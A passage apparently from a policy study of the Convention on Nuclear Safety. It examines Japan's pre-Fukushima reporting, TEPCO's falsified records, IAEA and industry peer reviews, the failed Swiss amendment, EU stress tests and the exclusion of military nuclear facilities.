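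The table sets the main statements beside the mission's findings and the later evidence.

| Subject | Government of Japan, 2010 | IAEA mission, 2007 | Evidence after the accident, from Čavoški | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's independence | NISA decides without the energy agency (p. 55) | "Effectively independent" (pp. 10, 13) | Independence "a mockery"; pro-nuclear questions arranged at seminars (pp. 374, 376) | Omission |
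| Tsunamis | Absent from the siting chapter (pp. 121–126) | Absent from the chapters on licensing and assessment (pp. 20–30) | Hazard underestimated; NISA had results and did not act (pp. 379–381) | Omission |
| Seismic checks | "Steadily progressing" (p. 9) | New guide mentioned, progress of checks not assessed (p. 29) | Partial check accepted; the rest put off until 2016 (p. 380) | False statement or undue optimism, depending on the date |
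| Severe accidents | "Technologically inconceivable" (p. 131); measures voluntary (p. 154) | No legal rules (p. 21); keep developing an approach (p. 23) | No adequate defence against extreme events (pp. 383–384) | Sincere error |
| Neighbouring countries | "No impact" (p. 126) | Not discussed in the chapter on licensing | Contaminated water released; notice came after the start (p. 386) | Probably sincere error |

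The labels depend on what officials knew, which is harder to establish than what they wrote. A NISA official who had read TEPCO's tsunami results and dismissed them as speculative would have considered the siting chapter complete without them, so the omission would have been an error of judgement.

### What other governments had asked

Japan received seven Challenges at the 2008 review meeting. One was to improve its periodic safety reviews "taking into account the possibility of back-fitting". Back-fitting means upgrading an old plant to meet newer standards, and Fukushima Daiichi had been running since 1971.

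The Government of Japan answered that its periodic reviews examined how companies operated their plants and did not cover the design. It said that it had not made back-fitting part of its system because the plants had sufficient safety margins, and that it would assess safety whenever a new insight about design came up. Japan disclosed its policy clearly in this reply, but its judgement about the margins was wrong.

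Reviewers in 2008 identified a weakness in Japan's national rules that very probably contributed to the accident. This is stronger evidence of thorough review than anything in the Swiss case. But Japan declined the advice in writing, and the other parties' next chance to press Japan on it was the meeting of 4 to 14 April 2011, which opened three and a half weeks after the tsunami.

Two of the other Challenges concerned earthquakes, one the recheck of existing plants and the other the condition of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. None of the Challenges mentioned tsunamis. Like Japan, the reviewers had concentrated on the hazard that had recently damaged a plant. Another Challenge asked Japan to act on the 2007 mission's advice and prepare for a follow-up visit. Japan had planned to invite the team back in February 2010 but postponed the visit because it would be more useful once NISA had made the improvements.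 The reason was sensible, but the delay meant that the national report of September 2010 contained only NISA's own account of its progress.

At the April 2011 meeting the parties reaffirmed their commitment to the convention's objectives, and in August 2012 they held an extraordinary meeting about the accident. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Second Extraordinary Meeting* (2012) covered external events first, with a separate part on what the regulator had done about them before 11 March 2011. That account would have been useful to other governments in 2010, before the accident.

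### Did Japan breach the convention?

Čavoški acknowledges that the convention's duties are vague and, like Handl, reads them alongside the IAEA's safety standards. Judging Japan by those standards, she finds that it failed to separate its regulator from the promoters of nuclear energy, re-evaluate the site properly, or improve an old plant whose backup power and cooling could not survive a flood.

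She then turns to due diligence, a state's duty to take proper care that activities under its control do not cause harm. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that this duty includes both adopting rules and vigilantly enforcing them on private operators. Japan therefore could not pass the blame to TEPCO. Čavoški concludes that both elements of state responsibility are present, because the conduct breached an international obligation and is attributable to the state.

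Her case is strongest on siting. Article 17 requires re-evaluation "as necessary", and it seems clearly necessary when a regulator receives new tsunami results for a coastal plant. Her case is weaker on Article 8, which requires a separation of functions but does not forbid putting both functions in one ministry. Japan could have cited ten foreign regulators in its defence. NISA's conduct supports her case better than its position within the ministry does. The standards support it less than she suggests because they did not bind Japan, though they are good evidence of what a careful state would have done.

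No government had brought a claim against Japan when Čavoški wrote. She thinks this may reflect tacit solidarity among states with reactors, since each could one day face a similar claim. Governments that hesitate to ask one another hard questions in closed meetings would be even less likely to sue.

Čavoški also argues that the accident showed the convention's monitoring to be ineffective, and she favours review by independent experts. However, the review was never meant to assess individual plants, as the parties recorded in 2008. This is a reasonable defence of foreign delegates who did not know the height of a sea wall or the location of a generator.

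The delegates' lack of information about Fukushima Daiichi does not excuse them for overlooking the national rules. They could have seen from the 2010 report that Japan did not require back-fitting, left severe-accident measures to the companies, and calculated risks without external events. They could also have asked why the chapter on siting did not mention tsunamis, given Japan's coastline. The review exists to find country-wide weaknesses like these, and reviewers had already identified the back-fitting problem in 2008. The monitoring failed because nothing followed from that finding and apparently nobody thought to ask about tsunamis.

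Independent experts might have done better, but the 2007 team's work gives some reason for doubt. Its members were experienced regulators who could question NISA's staff in person, and they did not raise tsunamis in their chapters on licensing and safety assessment either. They also visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which was struck by an earthquake that exceeded its design sixteen days after the mission ended.

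### Falsified records and a corroded reactor

A report is likely to look bad if it is checked only because an accident followed. Two discoveries in 2002, one in Japan and one in the United States, provide a comparison because they revealed faults without a disaster.

In 2000 the Japanese industry ministry received information that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. NISA took over the case when it was created the next year, and the public learned of it only in 2002. TEPCO then compared its own papers with those of General Electric, which had carried out inspections, and judged its conduct inappropriate in 16 of 29 cases, according to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine. By TEPCO's own account, a 1994 inspection of one reactor found cracks almost all the way round the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel. The Japanese version of the inspection report did not mention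 them. In another case the company asked for the mention of cracks to be deleted from the English version too, so that the versions would match when officials checked the records.

These were deliberate falsehoods, but a company told them to its regulator. A government that repeats what a company has told it can send a false report in good faith. NISA was also slow to check what the company told it. A chronology by TEPCO shows that, during an inquiry into a damaged steam dryer, NISA suggested that the company itself ask General Electric for information.

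The staff's reasons for not reporting faults resemble the costs in the earlier model. TEPCO explained that official approval of a new repair method could take a long time, and that employees feared the public reaction to any problem. They came to believe they did not have to report a fault if they thought it was not dangerous.

The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for Second Review Meeting* is dated October 2001, when the ministry had known of the allegations for about a year but the public still did not know. It is very unlikely that Japan used the report to tell foreign governments what NISA was not telling the Japanese public. If the report did not mention the allegations, that was an omission, though NISA could have said that it was still investigating.

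The next opportunity to discuss the scandal was the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004). Čavoški quotes an explanation and attributes it to the 2001 report, but that report was too early to discuss the scandal, and the quotation appears to come from the 2004 one. In it, Japan blamed ambiguous rules for companies' own inspections, the lack of criteria for acceptable cracks, and weak penalties. Čavoški reads this as an attempt to justify the regulator. It is also an admission, since the government was responsible for the rules and the penalties. In 2008 other parties asked Japan to finish reforming its inspections in light of the falsified data, and a new inspection system took effect in January 2009. The review had no part in exposing the problem, but it helped keep it on the agenda afterwards.

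The American case began in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC soon made the discovery public, long before the next national report was due in 2004. Any account in that report would have been a poor test of candour, because the United States could no longer keep the damage secret. The 2001 report could not have described the damage, because the NRC did not yet know about it.

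American reports are at least easier to check. The answers published with the NRC's *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2010) show whether the regulator evaded a question, but not whether it knew of something nobody asked about.

A few cases like these can show how a report goes wrong, but not how often. Each came to light through a tsunami, a tip-off or a repair crew, rather than through the review itself. Reports that concealed equally serious faults, at plants where nothing happened and nobody spoke up, are missing from the comparison. The Japanese record also does not prove that Japan was worse than other countries, because few governments have had their nuclear paperwork searched so thoroughly.

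The number of faults found depends heavily on how hard people look. After TEPCO discovered falsified cooling-water data at Fukushima Daiichi, the ministry ordered it to review its past records, and the company admitted further cases, including a faked test at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump had failed during a government inspection (Dawn, *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N plants*). In a wider search, power companies reported 97 cases of irregularities at the country's nuclear plants (Japan Press Weekly, *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations*, 2007). One case was an uncontrolled chain reaction in a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi on 2 November 1978, which lasted seven and a half hours. TEPCO disclosed it more than 28 years later, on 22 March 2007, by which time Japan had submitted three national reports under the convention.

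## Reviews that visit the plant, and the failed attempt to toughen the treaty

TEPCO faked the pump test at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa during a government inspection, so visitors can be deceived even at the plant. But they can ask to see the pump, which a foreign delegate reading a national report cannot do. Outside experts were visiting power reactors well before the convention existed. American operators began inspecting one another's plants in 1980, and the IAEA sent its first review team in 1983. If reactors have become safer since then, these visits may have contributed more than the exchange of reports.

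### Missions by invitation

The IAEA runs two main kinds of visit. Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) teams examine a country's regulator and its nuclear laws, as the foreign regulators did in Japan in 2007. Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) examine how a company runs a particular plant.

An IRRS mission starts with a formal request from the government, usually two or three years ahead. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards, which usually takes more than nine months, according to the IAEA. Between 12 and 21 experts, mostly regulators from other countries, read the result and then spend 9 to 15 days in the country. They interview officials and watch them work, in the office and at the sites they regulate. The team is also expected to verify what the regulator wrote about itself, which nobody is assigned to do under the convention.

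The host government keeps a good deal of control over the review. The IAEA consults it when picking the team. The government can ask to keep particular agencies or facilities out of the review, though it should justify leaving them out. It also checks the draft for factual errors and decides whether to publish the final report. Some hosts publish quickly. Japan received the report of its latest mission on 6 May 2026 and posted it within about a week, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Lithuania published its report less than two months after the visit ended, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026).

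In November 2026, at the South Korean government's request, an IAEA Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) with members from eight countries, including China and the United States, spent 16 days at unit 2 of the Shin Kori plant. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026), the team praised a virtual system in which control-room and field operators train together. It recommended that the plant strengthen its industrial safety arrangements and do more to stop radioactive contamination from spreading.

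Washington reports that OSART members typically have at least ten years' experience with nuclear power plants. Some teams have advised that it would be imprudent to keep running a reactor without improvements, but the state still decides whether to do so. The IAEA and the host agree beforehand which areas the team will assess (IAEA 2021). These areas concern the plant's operation much more than its design, so an OSART team might never check whether a sea wall is high enough. A government that wants that checked has to request a separate review of the site or the design.

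### What hosts do with the advice

In 1997 Washington cited a commentator who suspected that many governments ignored the advice because they just wanted to be told their plants were safe. He suggested that the IAEA refuse to start a review unless the state agreed to let a team return and check. Return visits are now a standard part of the OSART programme. For example, World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3* (2026) reported in November that a team had reviewed how a Japanese plant responded to advice from 2024 on running an ageing reactor.

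The IAEA found that when OSART teams returned, usually after 18 months, plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 percent of issues (World Nuclear News, *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*). Regulators were slower. IRRS follow-up teams checked 669 recommendations and suggestions between 2018 and 2022, and the IAEA says just under 85 percent had been closed, with individual countries ranging from 50 to 98 percent. Many of the open findings called for new nuclear laws or for more money and staff, which a regulator cannot supply by itself.

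These figures come from the agency that runs the visits, and they cover only hosts that let a team return. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) counts 227 OSART missions and 167 follow-ups in more than forty years, although some of the missing follow-ups were probably still to come. A high completion rate also doesn't account for problems the teams failed to notice. The 2007 team in Japan, for example, recommended little about NISA's independence because it thought NISA was independent.

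In March 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna reported that the latest team had observed "a highly independent regulator". The judgement is more plausible this time, because Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and gave its work to a commission outside the industry ministry. Not all reviews are so favourable, and the IAEA says the need to strengthen regulators' independence is a recurring finding.

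### Hostages of each other

Power companies submit to more frequent visits than governments do, and they keep the findings private. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

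The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the companies accepted this. Three Mile Island had convinced their executives that the public and the government would punish the whole industry for one company's accident. Even the owner of an excellent plant therefore stood to lose money if the worst plant had an accident. It helped that most utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew.

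But a shared fate was not enough to make the weaker companies improve. In its early years INPO dealt mainly with plant managers, some of whom took little notice. It gained influence by going to the companies' chief executives. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president showed them how the plants had scored, so the head of a badly run company had to face the other executives whose businesses he was endangering.

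Even this could fail for years, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO repeatedly criticised the management with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its senior management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO's authority rested partly on the NRC. A company that resisted its peers knew it might have to face a regulator that could close its plant.

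The companies also have money at stake in one another's plants. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and uses the ratings in setting premiums. Under federal liability law, every reactor owner must contribute if the damage from an accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own insurance.

INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if it published its reports. A campaign group sued for copies that INPO had given to the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. The IAEA makes much the same argument for the convention's closed sessions. The argument is stronger for INPO, because its teams can look at the equipment themselves instead of relying on the company's account of its condition.

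Chernobyl prompted operators to spread the idea abroad, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nearly every company with a commercial power reactor now belongs, including those in Russia and China. WANO's plant reviews are confidential too. They were voluntary at first, but after Fukushima the members agreed to a review of every plant about every four years.

An accident at one operator's plant can also hurt operators in other countries. Washington notes that the Netherlands dropped plans for two new reactors after Chernobyl, and Burns (2012) writes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that Germany and Italy gave up tentative plans for more nuclear power after Fukushima. But WANO has no international equivalent of the NRC to back it, and the head of a French utility has little influence over a state-owned company in Asia. TEPCO had been a member of WANO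 for more than twenty years when the tsunami struck.

Governments under the convention are in an even weaker position. They share the fear of a foreign accident that Rees described, but they have no visiting team, no ratings and no insurer to make the worst performer pay.

### Who can claim the improvement

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO was founded. In 2010 James Ellis, then its president, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that the typical number was now zero. An automatic shutdown means a safety system has worked, but frequent shutdowns suggest that equipment is failing or operators are making mistakes.

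It is hard to establish how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. Electricity markets were also deregulated and reactor ownership consolidated, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no unvisited plants to compare with the rest.

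The evidence that the convention produced these gains is much weaker, because most of the fall in automatic shutdowns had already happened when it entered into force. The convention may have done more in countries with younger regulators, such as China and Pakistan, whose representatives credited it with strengthening their regulators.

Visiting reviewers also missed some serious faults. INPO's teams did not find the corrosion at Davis-Besse before a repair crew did. A plant can have well-trained staff and few shutdowns while a rare hazard goes unexamined. Staff training and shutdown rates would have revealed little about the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi.

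### The case for compulsory visits

Soon after Fukushima, some officials wanted to stop host governments from choosing which plants were reviewed. In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, proposed that the agency review the safety of reactors picked at random, about one in ten over three years. Random selection would have kept a government from preparing one model plant for the reviewers. But the action plan that the IAEA's members endorsed that September only encouraged states to invite missions.

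Governments had resisted such proposals for decades. In 1986, five months after Chernobyl, a French delegate told the IAEA's General Conference that states could neither share nor delegate the power to regulate safety. The United States and Britain made similar statements, according to Montjoie in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 96* (2015). The position is partly a defence of sovereignty. There is also a democratic argument for it, because people who live beside a reactor can vote out a government that regulates it badly, but not an agency in Vienna.

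Burns, a former general counsel of the NRC, thought the modest response to Fukushima was pragmatic. He thought the accident showed a need for greater vigilance in applying the principles of nuclear safety, not a gap in the principles themselves. He was right that the principles were adequate, since Article 17 already required Japan to re-evaluate the hazards of its sites. But a government that isn't vigilant enough is unlikely to notice the problem itself, which is the best reason for sending in reviewers it did not choose.

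At the extraordinary meeting of August 2012, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require regular IAEA missions, and Russia proposed other amendments. The parties adopted none of these amendments and formed a working group to consider how to make the convention more effective and transparent.

### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried again, this time proposing a new paragraph on reactors for Article 18, which covers design and construction. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. The same objectives would apply to existing plants, so that their owners would identify and make appropriate improvements.

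The sentence on existing plants caused most of the disagreement. Owners can include a stronger containment or a filtered vent in a new design at moderate cost, but adding them to a reactor from the 1970s is expensive and sometimes impractical. By covering existing plants, the amendment addressed the weakness in Japan's rules that the 2008 review had found but failed to correct.

Amending the treaty does not always require consensus. A two-thirds majority of the parties voting can send a proposal to a diplomatic conference, as happened at the spring 2014 review meeting. European governments were the main supporters of that proposal, and its opponents included the United States and Russia.

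American officials argued that an amendment would take many years to enter into force, if it ever did. Three quarters of the parties would have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that had, so states would have different duties under the same treaty. The officials described the procedure fairly, but the American government also had about a hundred old reactors to consider, and its own regulator was already deciding which upgrades they needed. The State Department had defended the mild text of 1994 as a starting point, but twenty years later the United States opposed the first serious attempt to raise the treaty's requirements.

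At the diplomatic conference in Vienna on 9 February 2015, the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding, instead of the amendment. The declaration kept the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it called for regular safety assessments and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time, which is close to what Article 6 had required since 1996.

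The declaration has had some effect on the review because the parties agreed to cover its principles in their national reports. A reviewer can now ask a government how it would prevent long-term contamination around an old reactor, and the government can hardly reply that the question lies outside the convention. But it can still answer, as it can under Article 6, that an upgrade is not reasonably practicable.

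### What the European Union did instead

The European Union went further on both visits and design. In March 2011 its leaders asked for "stress tests" of the Union's nuclear plants. Every operator had to answer the same questions about earthquakes, floods, loss of power and cooling, and managing a severe accident. National regulators checked the answers, and in 2012 teams from other countries examined the regulators' reports and visited plants. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

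In October 2012 the European Commission reported that operators had not applied current standards when calculating earthquake risk at 54 of the 145 reactors and flood risk at 62. In the stress tests, a government could not leave out flooding the way Japan had left tsunamis out of its 2010 report. The tests left terrorist attacks to a separate group that worked much more secretly.

The Union then changed its law through a directive of July 2014 (2014/87/Euratom), which has much the same aim for reactor design as the Swiss amendment. Article 8e requires each member state to assess its regulator and legal framework at least every ten years and to invite an international peer review, usually an IRRS mission. The member states must also review one technical subject together at least every six years. ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews* describes this as a review by experts from the member states.

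| | Swiss amendment (proposed) | Vienna Declaration, 2015 | EU directive, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Similar aim | Similar aim |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives to find and make appropriate improvements | Make reasonably practicable or achievable improvements | Make reasonably practicable improvements |
| Outside review | No new duty | No new duty, but parties report on the principles | Peer review of the regulator and legal framework at least every ten years; joint review of one subject at least every six |
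| Legal force | Would bind states that ratified it | None | Binding, and the Commission can take a state to court |

The directive is no stricter about old reactors than the declaration, but a court can enforce it and member states have to invite outside reviewers. European governments could support the Swiss amendment without taking on much more, because most of them had already accepted a similar duty at home. The enforcement school would expect the deepest commitment to come from states that already had a court to enforce it, as it did here. Even those states kept the words "reasonably practicable".

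### Where the invitations come from

Outside Europe the visits remain voluntary, but even Russia and China have requested them. Russia asked for the OSART mission that went to its Novovoronezh plant in January 2025, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA also reports that China invited a team to its new San'ao plant that June, before the first reactor started commercial operation. In July, 24 experts finished reviewing China's regulator and advised that its staffing must keep up with the industry's growth, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

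Bangladesh left other parties' questions unanswered in the 2026 review, but in August 2025 it had let an IAEA team spend 18 days at Rooppur, its first nuclear power plant, as Nuclear News' *IAEA team visits Bangladesh’s preoperational nuclear plant* (2025) reports. The team almost certainly learned more about the plant than the other parties did from the review. A newcomer with few experts may well prefer a visit to a questionnaire because the visit brings help instead of more work.

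Some governments have invited the IAEA to visit after an attack. In May 2026 a drone strike set fire to a generator at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and one reactor lost its outside power. An IAEA mission later judged the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). In Ukraine, the IAEA kept staff at five nuclear sites throughout 2024, including Zaporizhzhia, and shared information about the sites with other states. At Zaporizhzhia, though, its staff can see only what the Russian forces allow.

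A host country can usually avoid questions it does not want to answer. When an IAEA team reviewed the Ostrovets plant's protection against external hazards in January 2017, Lithuania complained that Belarus had left the choice of site, Lithuania's main objection, out of the team's remit. Belarus could truthfully report that it had hosted an IAEA mission, and a reader who did not know the mission's scope might think the dispute was settled.

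There are also too few visits to cover everyone. The IAEA recommends an IRRS mission every ten years, but its teams carried out only four in 2024, plus three follow-ups. At that rate they would complete 40 in a decade, barely enough for the 37 parties with nuclear plants, and some missions go to countries without any. The seven countries on the IAEA's list for 2025 included Kenya, Norway, Thailand and Uganda, none of which had a nuclear power plant. Demand was also rising, with more than 21 requests for 2025 and 2026.

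Voluntary visits therefore fill much of the gap for governments and companies that want to find their own mistakes, including some outside the open democracies. They are much less useful against deliberate omission, because a government with something to hide can choose another plant, narrow the scope or withhold the report. A frank visit can also remove one reason for writing a frank national report, because the government has already received advice in private.

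A published mission report does give those parties something to compare with the government's own account. The two kinds of review can support each other, as when the convention's reviewers urged Japan to follow its IRRS team's advice. The parties could also ask every state to attach its latest mission reports to its national report. A government could still refuse, but it would have to do so in front of its country group.

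## Nuclear safety in military facilities outside the treaty

Several governments that publish IAEA reports on their power plants also run nuclear submarines, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety does not require them to report on the submarines' reactors. Article 2 defines a nuclear installation as a "land-based civil nuclear power plant", together with the storage and treatment facilities on the same site that directly serve it.

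The treaty covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants. "Land-based" excludes reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers, and probably Russia's floating power station at Pevek on the Arctic coast, although it is civil. "Civil" excludes any plant run for the armed forces. "Power plant" excludes factories that build and dismantle warheads, plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and reactors built to make plutonium.

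The definition depends on a plant's purpose rather than its danger. Russia ran three plutonium production reactors in Siberia, two at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk, that also supplied nearby cities with heat and electricity. They used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, as Chernobyl did, and had no containment building. They closed between 2008 and 2010, more than a decade after the convention entered into force, but Russia never had to report on them under it. Zaporizhzhia is still a civil plant under the treaty, although an army occupies it.

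### How military plants stayed out

Sixteen of the 24 government representatives GAO interviewed in 1993 wanted the treaty to cover more than power plants, since an accident is dangerous whatever its source. They most often named radioactive waste, but they also mentioned reprocessing, research reactors and military facilities. Seven, including the American representative, wanted it to cover only power reactors, arguing in part that these posed the most serious risk. American officials had also expected states to agree sooner on a narrow text.

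The point about risk has some force for submarine reactors, which typically produce less than a tenth of the heat of a large power reactor, but it is weaker for weapons plants. GAO noted that the draft would not cover the reprocessing plant at Tomsk-7 (now Seversk), a Russian military complex where a tank of uranium solution had exploded that April and contaminated land downwind. The accident happened during the negotiations but did not change the convention's scope. Russia later provided information for a detailed IAEA study of the accident, published in 1998, so military ownership did not prevent all disclosure.

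In February 1994 the chairman of the expert group said that limiting the treaty to land-based civil power plants was one of several fundamental compromises the experts had made early in the drafting. Two governments nevertheless tried to reopen it. Stoiber (1994), in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, briefed the NRC's commissioners on their proposals. India intended to move an amendment that would bring military installations into the treaty. Finland suggested a milder step, a voluntary declaration by each party that it would follow the relevant principles at all appropriate installations, civil and military. The Finns pointed out that the nuclear weapon states had made a similar declaration in 1986, and added that a state unwilling to make this one would reveal a weak safety culture.

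Finland was apparently asking for a promise about conduct, with no foreign review of military sites. The United States and Canada still protested to the Finnish government. According to draft instructions for the American delegation, which Stoiber attached to his briefing, the proposal in effect reopened the question of scope. The United States wanted a text that states could sign that September. The draft also warned that if states without nuclear plants used their votes to undo the compromises, the United States might face "difficult questions" about taking part at all.

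American officials had similar worries about what might happen after the treaty took effect. Heltemes (1994) warned in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention* that countries without reactors might come to make up two thirds of the parties and vote to substantially change the treaty's scope.

These papers are better evidence of how the exclusion survived than of why the negotiators first agreed to it. Secrecy was probably a large part of the reason, but the American instructions do not cite it as the reason for opposing Finland. The same instructions told the delegation to object if the IAEA asked to check all national reports for completeness and consistency, even though those reports would cover only civil plants. The United States therefore resisted even clerical scrutiny by an international body where it had few military secrets to protect,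 and the same dislike of outside supervision may explain some of its resistance to covering military plants.

The adopted convention contains neither proposal. When India signed, it declared that the treaty "should cover all nuclear power plants, civil and military", as reproduced in the IAEA's *Declarations/reservations and objections thereto* (2020). It hoped that the safety of military plants would receive attention too. India could easily take this position because the states with the largest military programmes were certain to resist. In 2000 the Indian government removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which is central to its weapons programme, from the oversight of its civil nuclear regulator.

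When Ukraine ratified the convention in 1998, it declared that the treaty would not apply to the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor, because it could not make the shelter safe on its own. Austria objected that this reservation jeopardised the treaty's object and purpose. By contrast, no government needed a reservation to exclude its submarines, so none had to justify the exclusion or face a similar objection.

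### Military material in the related treaties

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers more military facilities. Article 1 applies when an accident has caused, or may cause, a release across a border that could affect radiological safety in another state. Its list of facilities begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes submarine reactors and plutonium production reactors. It also lists fuel cycle and waste facilities without limiting them to civil ones.

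Article 1 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not list nuclear warheads among the sources of accidents that states must report. Article 3 says only that states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The five nuclear weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared in 1986 that they would do so for accidents with nuclear weapons, and Finland cited this precedent in 1994. A government that broke such a promise would probably not violate the convention.

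These governments gave up little by including military reactors in the notification treaty. A state must notify others only after an accident that might send enough radioactive material into another country to matter there. By then, foreign instruments would probably detect the release anyway. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident and what it knows of the cause, but it need not reveal how the reactor works or report near misses. Rivals would learn much more from regular national reports on a military reactor that was working well.

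The IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997) is more explicit about military programmes. It covers spent fuel from civilian reactors (Article 3(1)) and waste from civilian applications (Article 3(2)). Under Article 3(3), it does not apply to spent fuel or waste within military or defence programmes unless the state declares the material covered or the military programme has permanently transferred it to an exclusively civilian one. In the preamble, the parties recognise that the excluded material "should be managed in accordance with the objectives" of the convention. This resembles what Finland had wanted in 1994, but the preamble creates no duty to report.

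Governments have used a similar option for civil plants. Article 3(1) excludes spent fuel held at reprocessing plants unless the state declares reprocessing to be part of spent fuel management, and Britain, France and Japan have all reported on their plants. No state appears to have made a declaration that opens the waste of a working weapons or naval programme to review. The United States has come closest by describing the clean-up of old weapons sites such as Hanford in its national reports. The reactors that produced this military waste shut down decades ago, so describing it reveals little about current weapons.

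The 1997 treaty is a better guide to the effect of military status than the 1994 one because of its rule on transfers. A drum of waste is just as dangerous before it leaves a military programme as after, but the state does not have to report on it until the transfer. The 1994 convention also excluded civil research reactors and civil reprocessing plants, so it is unclear how much of its narrow scope was due to secrecy and how much to haste.

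Secrecy can also keep peer review out of civil plants. In 2001 an expert group at the IAEA considered how to strengthen the 1980 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, which deals with theft, and wanted to extend it to sabotage and to material in domestic use. According to an account published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the group thought the amendment should leave out military material and facilities, reporting obligations, a peer review mechanism and mandatory international oversight, among other things. The amendment that states adopted in 2005 covers only peaceful uses.

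The two treaties deal with some of the same reactors. Governments that answer foreign questions about a power plant's cooling system every three years did not want to answer questions about its fences and guards, although they have strong reasons to prevent sabotage. As with the air-defence battery, the details that advisers need would also help an attacker. This reluctance is a more worrying precedent for military AI than the exclusion of submarines, because it depends on the type of information rather than on who owns the plant.

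### The bodies that oversee military sites

Nuclear-armed states have set up national bodies to do some of what a civil regulator does. The table compares four of them.

| Body | Who appoints its head or members | What it can order | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Nothing, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations publicly | Recommendations, letters and frequent reports from weapons sites |
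| Naval Reactors (US) | The president and Senate, for an eight-year term | Almost anything, since it also designs the reactors and oversees their operation | Yearly figures on radiation doses, releases and waste |
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (UK) | The Ministry of Defence | Improvements, or a halt to unsafe work, within the defence programme | Very little since 2017 |
| Defence nuclear safety authority, ASND (France) | The government, by decree | Inspections and corrective measures; ministers take the main licensing decisions | General accounts of its work, with the technical files kept secret |

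Congress created the American board in 1988, after the Energy Department had for years supervised its own weapons plants and let many of them decay. No more than three of the board's five members may belong to one party. The board can hold hearings and summon witnesses, and it keeps inspectors at the main sites, but its influence depends mostly on publicity. In October 2009 it warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the plutonium facility in Los Alamos could expose people nearby to more than a hundred times the dose in the department's guideline. The department accepted the board's recommendation and began to strengthen the building.

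The United States publicly disclosed this unresolved fault in a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The warning revealed nothing about how to build a warhead. It was considerably more candid than Japan's national report of the following year, which did not discuss tsunamis at civil plants.

The board's independence is fragile, however. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to amend the law the next year to confirm that access. In 2025 departures left the board with fewer than the three members it normally needs to adopt a formal recommendation. Its staff could keep inspecting, but a president who dislikes the board's advice can weaken it by leaving seats empty.

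The board has no legal authority over naval propulsion. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, designs the reactors, trains the crews and regulates its own work. This arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the independence that Article 8 requires of civil regulators. Yet the programme has a very good reputation, and it reports that its ships have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release that harmed people or the environment.

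Most of the evidence for this comes from the programme itself, but GAO auditors also reviewed its laboratories and prototype reactors and reported in 1991 that they had found no significant deficiencies. The NRC has advised on new reactor designs, and a large release in a foreign harbour would be hard to hide. The Navy has also disclosed smaller failings. In 2014 it announced that sailors who trained reactor operators in South Carolina had cheated on their own qualification exams, and it later expelled at least 34 of them.

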